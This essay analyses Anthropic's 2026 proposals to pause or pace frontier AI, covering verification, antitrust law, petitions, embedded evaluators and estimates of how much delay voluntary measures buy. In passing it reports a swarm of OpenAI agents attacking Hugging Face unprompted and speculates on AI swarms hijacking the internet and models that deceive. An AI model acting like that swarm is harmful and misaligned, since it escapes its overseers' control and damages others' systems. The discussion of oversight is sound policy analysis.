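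Anthropic has asked Congress for a much narrower power. In a June interview for Good Morning America's *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI* (2026), Amodei said the government should be able to block the deployment of unsafe AI "in a narrow way." By October, the company had given some congressional offices a draft bill that would let the government block the release of a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). A power to block releases wouldn't by itself stop a company from training a superintelligence and using it internally.

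Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. Amodei's proposals for slowing down were so new that the team was still working out whether it could turn them into legislation. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that a company that circulates a bill is showing lawmakers what it is asking for. That seems right. Lawmakers who read only the draft would have had little idea that Anthropic's chief executive had just called for slower AI development.

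Amodei proposed broader legislation at the end of November, but this did not satisfy supporters of a ban. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," Casar said, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

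## The 2026 proposal for a coordinated, verifiable pause

Anthropic came closest to endorsing a pause on June 4, 2026, when the Anthropic Institute published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Favaro and Clark. They argued that AI is speeding up its own development, that people could lose control of it as a result, and that the world should have a way to slow or stop AI development before that happens. Most of the essay presents evidence of the speedup, and five paragraphs near the end discuss a pause.

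### The evidence that AI is speeding up AI development

Some of the evidence was already public. METR measures how long tasks take skilled people, then finds the task length that an AI model completes in half of its attempts. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could manage software tasks of about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could manage tasks of 12 hours. According to Anthropic, this length once doubled every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. Starting from 12 hours, a year at the old rate would bring it to about 39 hours, or one working week, while a year at the new rate would bring it to 96 hours, or more than two working weeks.

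Benchmarks like this can't show whether AI is speeding up research at an AI company, so Anthropic also published internal data.

| What Anthropic measured | Result | How it got the figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 | Counted lines of code | Measures quantity, and "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity |
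| Researchers' output | About 4 times as much with the model Mythos Preview as without AI | Took the median estimate in a poll of 130 staff | Staff may overestimate, and Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat lower |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months | Had a Claude model judge each session | The judge is also an AI, and the mix of tasks changes |
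| Speeding up code that trains a small model | About 52-fold in April 2026, against 3-fold in May 2025 | Gave each new model the same test | Depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves |
| Choosing the next step in research | Better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% in five months | Had a Claude model compare the choices at 129 moments | Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had taken a detour |

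The 52-fold figure is the speedup Claude achieved when rewriting a small program that Anthropic had given it. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make that program four times faster. Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, misread the figure as meaning that Claude's own code ran 52 times faster than a year earlier.

The result on research choices calls for even more caution, because when Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If we assume, for illustration, that researchers choose badly at one moment in ten, the best model's suggestions would be better than their choices about 24% of the time overall. That would make the model useful for a second opinion, but far from able to replace the researcher.

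The most impressive result came from a safety research experiment in which Anthropic had teams of Claude agents study how well a weak model could supervise a stronger one. Results were scored from 0%, the weak model's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 in computing power. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the agents' solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

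Together, these results suggest that Claude had become very good at research others had defined. Favaro and Clark agreed that people were still better at choosing goals, and said of full RSI that "we are not there yet." They thought AI development was probably heading toward a stage where AI does most of the work and people set the direction.

Critics thought the essay exaggerated this. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it a "bait and switch" because it showed faster coding under human direction, not a system improving itself (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control*). Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that the evidence showed a helpful technology but not "a great leap" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI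 scientist, argued that physical constraints limit how fast AI can improve itself (Fudan University, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?*, 2026).

In partial answer, Favaro and Clark wrote that big new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. They said Claude is good at that kind of work, and that even if it never learns to choose good research problems, each researcher can direct far more work than before. They also accepted that a shortage of chips or energy might stop the trend, but thought a stall was unlikely.

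Marcus is right that Anthropic had not shown a system improving itself, but the essay didn't claim that it had. Tom's Hardware made the better criticism that Anthropic hadn't separated progress due to AI's help from progress due to more computing power, more data and human research.

METR has since provided some of what was missing. After about 11 weeks of examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, it estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR's researchers believed that much of the speedup came from AI's help. This supports the essay's claim of a speedup, but doesn't show that AI could soon do the work without people.

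### What a credible pause would require

Favaro and Clark wrote that a meaningful pause would have to meet several conditions:

- Several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier take part.
- They come from more than one country.
- They all agree to stop under the same conditions.
- Each can verify that the others have stopped, and nobody can use the pause to get ahead in secret.

The essay also said the agreement would need a trigger, an end and someone to adjudicate, but didn't propose any. It cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, an arms control agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, as evidence that rivals can verify each other's compliance. But it said that such arrangements took decades to build, and that "we don't have that long."

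Anthropic compares training runs with missile silos, and the differences between them explain much of the difficulty of verifying a pause. A silo is a large, fixed structure with one purpose, so an inspector who finds one knows what it is for. A training run takes place inside a data center, on chips that can also serve ordinary customers, so an inspector who finds the data center still has to learn what the chips are doing. Developers also have a strong incentive to cheat, because one that continues while the others pause could take the lead.

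Research would be even harder to inspect. Fudan University pointed out that outsiders can hardly detect a better algorithm, and that much advanced AI work is moving into classified settings. In May 2026, the US Defense Department announced agreements to put eight companies' AI on its classified networks. It is hard to imagine the Pentagon letting Chinese inspectors examine those networks, or China offering similar access.

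Anthropic did not propose a specific method of verification and said the Institute would research verification. One possible method is to monitor chips. Goldstein argued that nobody could enforce a pause without controlling the supply chain for AI chips and physically checking how people use them. The supply chain is fairly easy to monitor because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates manufacturing. But counting chips shows only how much training a country could do, so inspectors would still need to see inside the data centers.

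*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a scheme that specifies what would trigger a pause and what would end it, both of which Anthropic left open. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If one company's model fails, the company pauses work on it and notifies the others, which pause work on similar models. The companies investigate the danger, fix it and resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. But the scheme relies on developers to test honestly and report their failures, so it wouldn't catch a company that trained a model in secret.

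Outside evaluators could check some of this, and METR's review of Anthropic is a useful trial. Anthropic chose to let METR in, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers speed up. That is a sensible reason, but it would apply equally to every company in a coordinated pause. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Rivals would therefore have to trust the evaluator's judgment without seeing the evidence behind it, and American and Chinese companies might struggle to find an evaluator they both trusted.

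### Whether Anthropic called for a pause

The many headlines saying that Anthropic wanted a global pause annoyed ControlAI, which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence. ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* argued that the essay asked only for the option to pause.

ControlAI is right about this. Favaro and Clark asked for the means to pause and said what they expected Anthropic to do if others stopped, but they did not ask any company to stop in June 2026. In The Interview podcast's *Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder* (2026), Clark told the BBC that the AI industry had a gas pedal but no brake pedal, and that "we want to build that brake pedal." When Anderson Cooper asked him on CNN whether Anthropic wanted the industry to slow or pause, he began his answer with "We're going to keep building it."

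The headlines had some basis, though. The essay also said that effectively slowing the technology, if it were possible, "would likely be a good thing." It therefore endorsed both the ability to slow down and slowing down itself, provided the least cautious developers couldn't use the time to catch up.

ControlAI went further and accused Anthropic of being vague on purpose, so that worried people and investors would each hear what they wanted. It pointed out that OpenAI published a post about a week later that also mentioned slowing development "when needed" without committing to anything. The accusation is hard to prove from the text, because a company that sincerely wanted a pause but didn't know how to verify it might write the same way.

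The Future of Life Institute also wants to stop the race to superintelligence, but it welcomed the essay. In its *Statement* (2026), Aguirre said AI companies were recognizing, publicly and privately, that a slowdown in some kinds of development was crucial, and that this "should give everyone hope." The institute and ControlAI seem to disagree mostly about tactics. An admission from a leading developer helps campaigners persuade others, but ControlAI worried that supporters would mistake vague words for a victory.

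### Those who thought a pause unworkable

The Internet Governance Project, a research group, argued that an effective pause would need every government and every computer company to comply. It said that countries wouldn't trust each other enough to stop and wouldn't want to expose their best technology to inspectors, and that nobody could force a large country to keep its word. It added that a pause that did work would involve "systematic surveillance" of computing worldwide.

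The group also doubted that better verification would solve the problem. It had tried to help create a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks, and found that people knew what to do but couldn't get rival countries to commit to it. That is a good reason not to expect much from the Institute's research alone. But the claim that every company must comply is too strong. Anthropic wanted an agreement among developers at or near the frontier, and very few companies can afford to be there. More would reach it during a long pause as training became cheaper, which would strengthen the objection.

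Others thought particular participants would refuse. Goldstein supported Anthropic's warning but noted that its discussion of the problem never mentions the word "China", although no global pause could work without Beijing. Giansiracusa saw "zero chance" of a slowdown even without considering China, because Elon Musk would never agree to one. In September, however, Musk was among the executives who publicly agreed with Amodei's call to slow down together.

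The day before Anthropic's essay appeared, OpenAI argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and that no single lab should decide the pace of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. Anthropic's position is fairly close to this, since it also wanted people outside AI companies to take part. But it described an arrangement among developers and said little about what governments would do.

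### The charge that a pause would serve Anthropic

The essay's timing made people suspicious. Anthropic had recently raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. It filed confidentially for its share offering on June 1, published the essay on June 4 and released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9.

Some critics saw the essay as advertising. Fudan University observed that figures showing how dangerous AI was becoming also showed investors how capable Anthropic's models were. Altman had earlier called the company's approach "fear-based marketing." Clark explained to Axios that Anthropic had always found it best to "give people a sense of what's coming" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026).

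The timing is weak evidence, because Anthropic was already discussing a halt to AI progress in 2023, long before it had shares to sell to the public. A company trying to attract investors also would not normally tell them that it might stop improving its main product. Still, Anthropic risked little by saying so, because it was unlikely to have to pause soon under the conditions it had set.

A more serious charge is that Anthropic wants rules that would hurt its competitors. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, has accused it of "regulatory capture," meaning that it uses fear to get regulations that only large companies can easily follow. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, asked whether a pause was meant to freeze the market while Anthropic was in a strong position.

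Anthropic rejects the charge, as Nolan noted in June. Amodei gave a fuller answer on X in August, which Kahn (2026) summarized in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. Amodei said Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or training spending, or apply only to the most advanced models. Sacks replied that a regulator would create long testing queues and put the United States at a disadvantage to China.

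Amodei's exemptions are a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to burden startups, but they don't fully answer Mueller, because a pause's effect on competition depends on what it stops. If developers agreed not to train anything better than the best existing model, the companies behind could catch up, but if everyone had to stop where they were, the leader would keep its advantage. Anthropic didn't say which kind of pause it had in mind, and judging whether its proposal is self-serving starts with that question rather than with its motives.

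### Why rivals may not be allowed to agree

American competition law might forbid a pause even if companies wanted one and could verify it. Felstead (2026) explained in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms, but they condemn some kinds whatever the justification, including agreements to limit output. A pause is an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products, so a court might well treat it as an agreement to limit output.

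The risk depends on how the pause works. Felstead compared several versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme:

- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk, because there is no agreement.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses, the companies have a better defense than if they had agreed directly. But one company's failed test still restricts the others' output.
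- If the companies formally agree to pause together, the risk is much higher.

The features that make a pause credible also make it look like an illegal agreement. Firm commitments, a duty to notify the other companies, verification and penalties for cheating would all help a prosecutor prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

A company could argue that the pause was necessary for safety, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defense from an engineers' professional society, which had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that competing on price would lead to dangerous work. The Court's reason was that the law is based on the assumption that competition is good and doesn't let an industry decide otherwise. Felstead thought a court might be more lenient when the danger was a catastrophe for people outside the market. But a company's lawyers would still have to warn it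 about years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who could sue even if the federal government didn't.

Felstead suggested two remedies. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which have opened a joint inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors, could issue guidance on when they may cooperate for safety. Or Congress could require developers to stop when their models cross specified thresholds, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Guidance would be quicker, but only a law would give companies much protection from the states. Felstead opposed a general exemption for AI companies because they could use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

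In its June 2023 comments to the US government on AI accountability, Anthropic had already asked regulators to clarify what safety coordination the antitrust laws allow. It therefore knew about the antitrust problem well before June 2026, but the essay does not mention it.

Some politicians have since asked companies to do what worries the lawyers. In September, state lawmakers called on all frontier labs to "immediately" set up a pacing framework that the labs would negotiate jointly and let third parties verify (New York State Assembly, 2026). Anthropic does not appear to have replied.

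### The July petition

The petition "Pacing the Frontier," published on July 28, 2026, took a less legally risky approach by asking the U.S. government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI takes over more of AI development. It said every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

The open letter had 1,224 signatures within about a day, 1,293 by July 30 according to Notebookcheck, and more than 1,300 by August 4, when Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, endorsed it in his office's *STATEMENT* (2026). The signatories from Anthropic included Amodei and his co-founders Clark, Kaplan, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. An early count, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, found 546 signatures from Anthropic, or about 10% of its staff, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind.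 These percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn.

Anthropic also endorsed the petition as a company and linked it to the June essay. OpenAI endorsed it too. According to Axios, Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace AI.

The petition is weaker than the essay in that it doesn't say what any company would do once the tools existed. It also doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted to be able to slow down later, with support from a third party.

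This restraint probably explains much of the support. Mowshowitz thought it let people sign even if they doubted that the time to slow down had come. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could destroy humanity, thought the petition was still "softpedaling." He said that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately. But a petition to stop AI development immediately would have attracted far fewer of the people building AI, and their support made this one newsworthy.

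### What became of the promised talks

In June, Anthropic promised to hold talks over the following months with officials, researchers, civil society groups and rival developers, and to publish the results. Six months later, there doesn't appear to be any public account of the talks or their results. They may have happened in private, and companies have good reasons to discuss a pause quietly, including antitrust law. But Anthropic had said that people outside AI companies should take part, and the Internet Governance Project had said it looked forward to an invitation. Outsiders can't judge whether such people took part until Anthropic publishes something.

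## Slowing down without stopping

The July petition asked for tools that would let the world slow AI development later. By mid-September, Amodei wanted companies to start slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that investing in safety was no longer enough and that capabilities had to improve more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned over safety concerns a few days earlier.

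Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, since Anthropic and others had experienced similar but less severe incidents.

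The first reason is that models may improve faster than safety researchers can study them. The second concerns models that already misbehave, so it would justify delay even if progress were steady.

### Three steps, and the one Anthropic took alone

Amodei proposed a plan with three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished models.
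2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress." Some of this needs government support, partly because of antitrust law.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed on its own to the first step, admitting evaluators, and asked governments to require it of other companies. Amodei called this step the key to verifying any promise about pace. But a company can admit evaluators and still build as fast as before, so as of September Anthropic had not yet promised to slow any of its work.

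Anthropic kept the promise quickly. By October 15, a team from METR had started work with employee-like access, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It said evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

Dave Karpf, who has written for years about manifestos by technology executives, doubted that this would work. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepted that Amodei was sincere but objected to letting the industry police itself. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replied that banks accept supervisors only because the government requires it and can impose large fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000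 a year, so evaluators who earn a fifth of that will eventually apply to work there, he argued. If they earn as much as Anthropic's staff, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. He compared the arrangement to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in scandal.

METR's record so far is better than that. It has published findings that were awkward for Anthropic, including that the company's models might already have crossed the threshold for automated AI research. But Anthropic chose to let METR in, decides what to redact and could end the arrangement. Amodei responded in November by proposing to make embedded evaluators a legal requirement. That would address Karpf's point about enforcement, but not the difference in pay.

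Karpf also complained that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them once they became inconvenient. He noted that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the share offering. It is hard to assess whether the proposals would all benefit Anthropic without knowing what the rules would require. The complaint about revision has some support in Anthropic's history, since the company had dropped its duty to pause seven months earlier.

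### From blocking releases to blocking training

On November 30, Amodei followed his September essay with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which he asks for much stronger laws than he had wanted in June.

Amodei set out his June proposals in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He explained that Anthropic had previously supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures and test results, because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take. He thought the risks were now clear, and he wanted regulation like that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which can stop unsafe aircraft from flying. Qualified outsiders would test large models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a model's release.

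Amodei said stronger measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than airplanes. But he did not think lawmakers should get ahead of themselves.

Later events exposed a weakness in the comparison with aircraft. A regulator can wait until someone wants to fly an aircraft, because it doesn't endanger the public while engineers are designing it. But an AI model can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did during a test, and it can help build a more dangerous successor even if no customer ever uses it.

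In November, Amodei set out five principles for legislation that mostly address this gap:

1. **Risk assessments.** A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or deploys one internally, and publicly discloses serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organizations they license, test frontier models.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to admit them.
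4. **A speed limit to prevent full RSI.** After developing a significantly more capable model, a company waits before using it to improve later ones. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The government blocks the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

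| | June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government could block | Release | Release, internal deployment and training |
| When a company would have to assess risks | Before release | Also when it starts training a model or using it internally |
| AI that helps to build AI | One of four risks to test for | A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend |
| Outsiders inside the company | Testers and auditors | Also embedded evaluators with employee-like access |

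The fifth principle is an example of what Leicht called a safety gate, which amounts to a pause if no company can meet the standard. Amodei therefore opposes a pause but supports a law that could halt frontier training. The two positions are consistent if he expects companies to meet the standard fairly quickly, but the law would still apply if he were wrong.

The AI Futures Project thinks a gate is the wrong policy for now. Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. One advantage of a cap is that an inspector could check it by measuring something physical. A gate requires someone to judge whether a model is safe enough, and Lifland expects unavoidable disputes about that because the science of risk assessment is so poor. He still wants the government to be able to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the dangers of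 their own work.

Amodei also addressed criticism of the draft bill Anthropic gave congressional offices in October. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, and several policy researchers thought the draft would override stricter state laws and make it too hard for the federal government to stop a dangerous model. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling," with states free to go further in most areas. He added that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm caused by its carelessness. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with both points.

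### What Anthropic is doing without a law

Amodei announced several voluntary measures as first steps toward his principles. The table gives their terms.

| Measure | Terms | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it in research aimed at making future models more capable | An experiment, with no promised duration; the wait may get longer |
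| Training delay | Pretraining of the next model moves from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks | A single delay, which Anthropic will extend if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security |
| Staff moves | Dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards; more than 100 others are following | Indefinite for the first group, with no minimum term |
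| Limits on new models | Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the full internal deployment of one | No published end date |
| Embedded evaluators | METR and others assess the company from inside | A commitment since September |

Most of these details come from the essay and two news reports, Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) also reports the pause on general releases.

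Amodei described only the waiting period as an experiment, but Anthropic could withdraw any of the measures. He wrote that the company hopes "to formalize over time" what it is doing, so it evidently hasn't yet. The staff moves are probably the hardest to reverse, because teams that have lost more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, can't rebuild quickly.

The wording of the waiting period gives Anthropic a lot of discretion. The company decides which models advance the frontier. The 14 days start when training ends, but developers can test and use unfinished versions of a model before then, and Amodei's wording doesn't mention those versions. The waiting period also covers only research "aimed at" improving capabilities. This clearly, and rightly, allows Anthropic to use a new model to study safety. It might also allow the company to use the model to repair the software on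 which capability researchers run their experiments. None of this means Anthropic will exploit the gaps, but a law based on this wording would need to close them.

Anthropic delayed pretraining mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. The Straits Times reports that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic is also replacing software from outside suppliers with its own code, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Rumors had spread that weekend that Anthropic's AI had found new ways to defeat encryption. The company has not confirmed them, and some experts dismissed them as probably overblown.

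Some readers suspected that the delay didn't change Anthropic's plans. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent those weeks on reinforcement learning anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a lie about something so public. METR's evaluators could settle the question, since they have the access to see whether Anthropic had planned to start a run in November.

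Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, Ortutay reported, so investors, at least, did not treat the delay as a serious cost. The delay could still be genuine, but the rise makes it weaker evidence that Anthropic will sacrifice a lot of money for safety.

Amodei had offered better evidence of that in October, when he answered Calvin's accusation that Anthropic just wanted to win the race to superintelligence. He revealed that Anthropic had trained a model of its powerful Mythos class by February but did not release it publicly until June, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026). Until its safeguards against cyberattacks were ready, Anthropic shared the model with only a few partners, who used it to strengthen their defenses. The company probably lost a large part of its lead with customers because of the delay.

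Holding back Mythos didn't necessarily slow Anthropic's research. Staff were already using a preview version, and in the poll Anthropic published in June, they said it greatly increased their output. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse, but a company that wants to slow self-improvement has to restrict its own use of the model. The waiting period is Anthropic's first attempt to do that.

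### How much time this buys

The AI Futures Project has estimated how long these measures would delay two milestones. The first is an AI that matches the best human AI researchers, which would fully automate AI research. The second is an AI that could automate nearly all white-collar work. The group ran its model of AI progress with and without each measure, across a wide range of assumptions, and took the median delay.

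| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

For Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay, the group gives only the figure of two to three days, for the arrival of dangerous capabilities.

The estimates for the waiting periods depend on generous assumptions. For the longer wait, the group assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model, although Amodei proposed it only for models with "significantly greater capabilities." For the 14-day wait, the group assumed that the company would follow the rule throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress, which Anthropic has not promised. Lifland also warns that all the figures are very uncertain.

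A simplified example with invented numbers shows why a six-week delay gains less time than a 14-day one. Suppose AI research runs 10% faster with each new model than with the one before.

Anthropic now starts a pretraining run six weeks late. Its researchers keep working during those weeks and find ways to train more efficiently, so the run takes less time and the new model arrives only four weeks late. For those 28 days, the researchers use the old model, which makes them about 9% slower than they would be with the new one, so they lose about two and a half days of work.

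A 14-day wait with each new model delays them by only about a day and a quarter, but the delays add up. After 12 models, research is about three times as fast as at the start, and they have lost about 15 days. After 24 models, research is almost ten times as fast, and they have lost about a month.

So the pretraining delay adds little overall delay, because it postpones a single improvement in the researchers' tools while the researchers keep working. To get six weeks of delay from a six-week halt, Anthropic would have to stop the research too. The pretraining delay may still be worthwhile for other reasons. If the new model's weights are much harder to steal in January than they would have been in November, that is a benefit the group's estimate doesn't count.

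Amodei has said he wants a much longer delay than this. In September, he argued that an extra "year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic's own waiting period would add about two weeks, and his proposed law would initially add about two months. If the delay grows roughly in proportion to the wait, the agency would have to lengthen the wait to a year or more to provide the time he wants. Otherwise, most of that time would have to come from his fifth principle or from an agreement with China.

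Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, made a rougher calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposed that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond human control. With a 14-day wait for each, he calculated a total delay of 84 days, which appalled him. His figure is higher than the AI Futures Project's because he assumed that researchers would make no progress during the waits.

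After the September essay, Häggström had compared Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 50 when he should stop the car. After seeing the new figures, he concluded that 85 would have been more accurate than 50. He also objected that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone but won't adopt them alone. He believes that a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do.

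Amodei in effect replies that 14 days is "a first small step" that Anthropic may extend. According to The Straits Times, he also said that even a short wait prevents a new model from being put to work immediately on the next one. This seems to be the best argument for the wait. Two weeks also gives people a chance to test a model before they depend on it, and lets Anthropic learn how such a rule works in practice, which Lifland also considers useful.

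Amodei didn't explain why Anthropic could manage 14 days but not 60. The likely reason is competition. If the leading American companies are only a few months apart, as he says, a two-month wait could erase most or all of any lead Anthropic has. That is a reason to want a law, but it also means that the length of Anthropic's wait depends on how long it can wait without falling behind, rather than on how long it takes to check a model.

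### What "infeasible and undesirable" rules out

In the November essay, Amodei wrote that he still thinks "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable." His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he thinks companies can build it safely. He added that "we would stop" if Anthropic lost confidence that safe AI was possible.

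All three are mainly reasons why a pause would be undesirable. His case that it would be infeasible is in his January essay, where he argued that rivals would continue and that nobody could enforce an agreement. The point about authoritarian states also depends on infeasibility, because a pause wouldn't let China build AI first if China could be relied on to keep to it.

The benefits of AI are a serious argument against delay. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and if AI brings such cures sooner, any delay will lead to some deaths. But this argument applies equally to a slowdown. Amodei has said that an extra year or two would be worth having, so he can't reject a one-year pause just because it would postpone cures by a year. He would need to show that a pause is a worse use of the year than a slowdown, for example because development would restart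 badly.

That leaves Amodei's belief that companies can build AI safely. Mowshowitz calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment, in which companies can make the risk acceptable by doing their jobs very well and being moderately cautious. He grants that it works fairly well for today's systems, whose safeguards solve most of the problems in practice, but he doesn't think it will work for superintelligence. He thinks Amodei has to believe the theory because nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier to improve everyone's standards.

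Amodei replies that building AI isn't like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. That is surely true, but it doesn't show how far care can reduce the risk, which could still be too high to justify going ahead.

The promise to stop is hard to interpret because someone could believe that safe AI is possible without believing that Anthropic is about to build it. They could think that humanity will build safe AI after 30 years of research, and also that the next few models will probably be disastrous. Read literally, the promise wouldn't require that person to stop.

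Amodei's past reactions suggest what evidence would not persuade him to stop. He has reportedly put the chance of disaster at 15% to 25%, and Anthropic continued. The attack on Hugging Face and the lesser incidents at Anthropic persuaded him to slow down, but not to stop. Stopping must therefore require something considerably worse. One possibility is a dangerous fault, such as deception, that returned in each new model despite every attempt to remove it and became harder to detect as the models improved. Another is that embedded evaluators might find that Anthropic could no longer tell whether its models were aligned.

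Even then, an optimist could always say that researchers hadn't solved the problem yet, because no number of failures proves that safe AI is impossible. To make the promise testable, Anthropic would have to say in advance which failures would count and how long it would keep trying.

Amodei also didn't say who "we" are. The chief executive could presumably order a halt, and the board could overrule or replace him. METR can publish its opinion, but neither it nor the outside reviewers under the Responsible Scaling Policy can stop a training run. Most of the people who would decide have spent years arguing that Anthropic should stay at the frontier.

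Amodei's proposed law would address this better than his promise does. It would let the government block training that presents "an unacceptable risk to the public." That is a much lower bar than showing that safe AI is impossible, so the law could stop Anthropic on weaker evidence than Anthropic has said it would need to stop itself.

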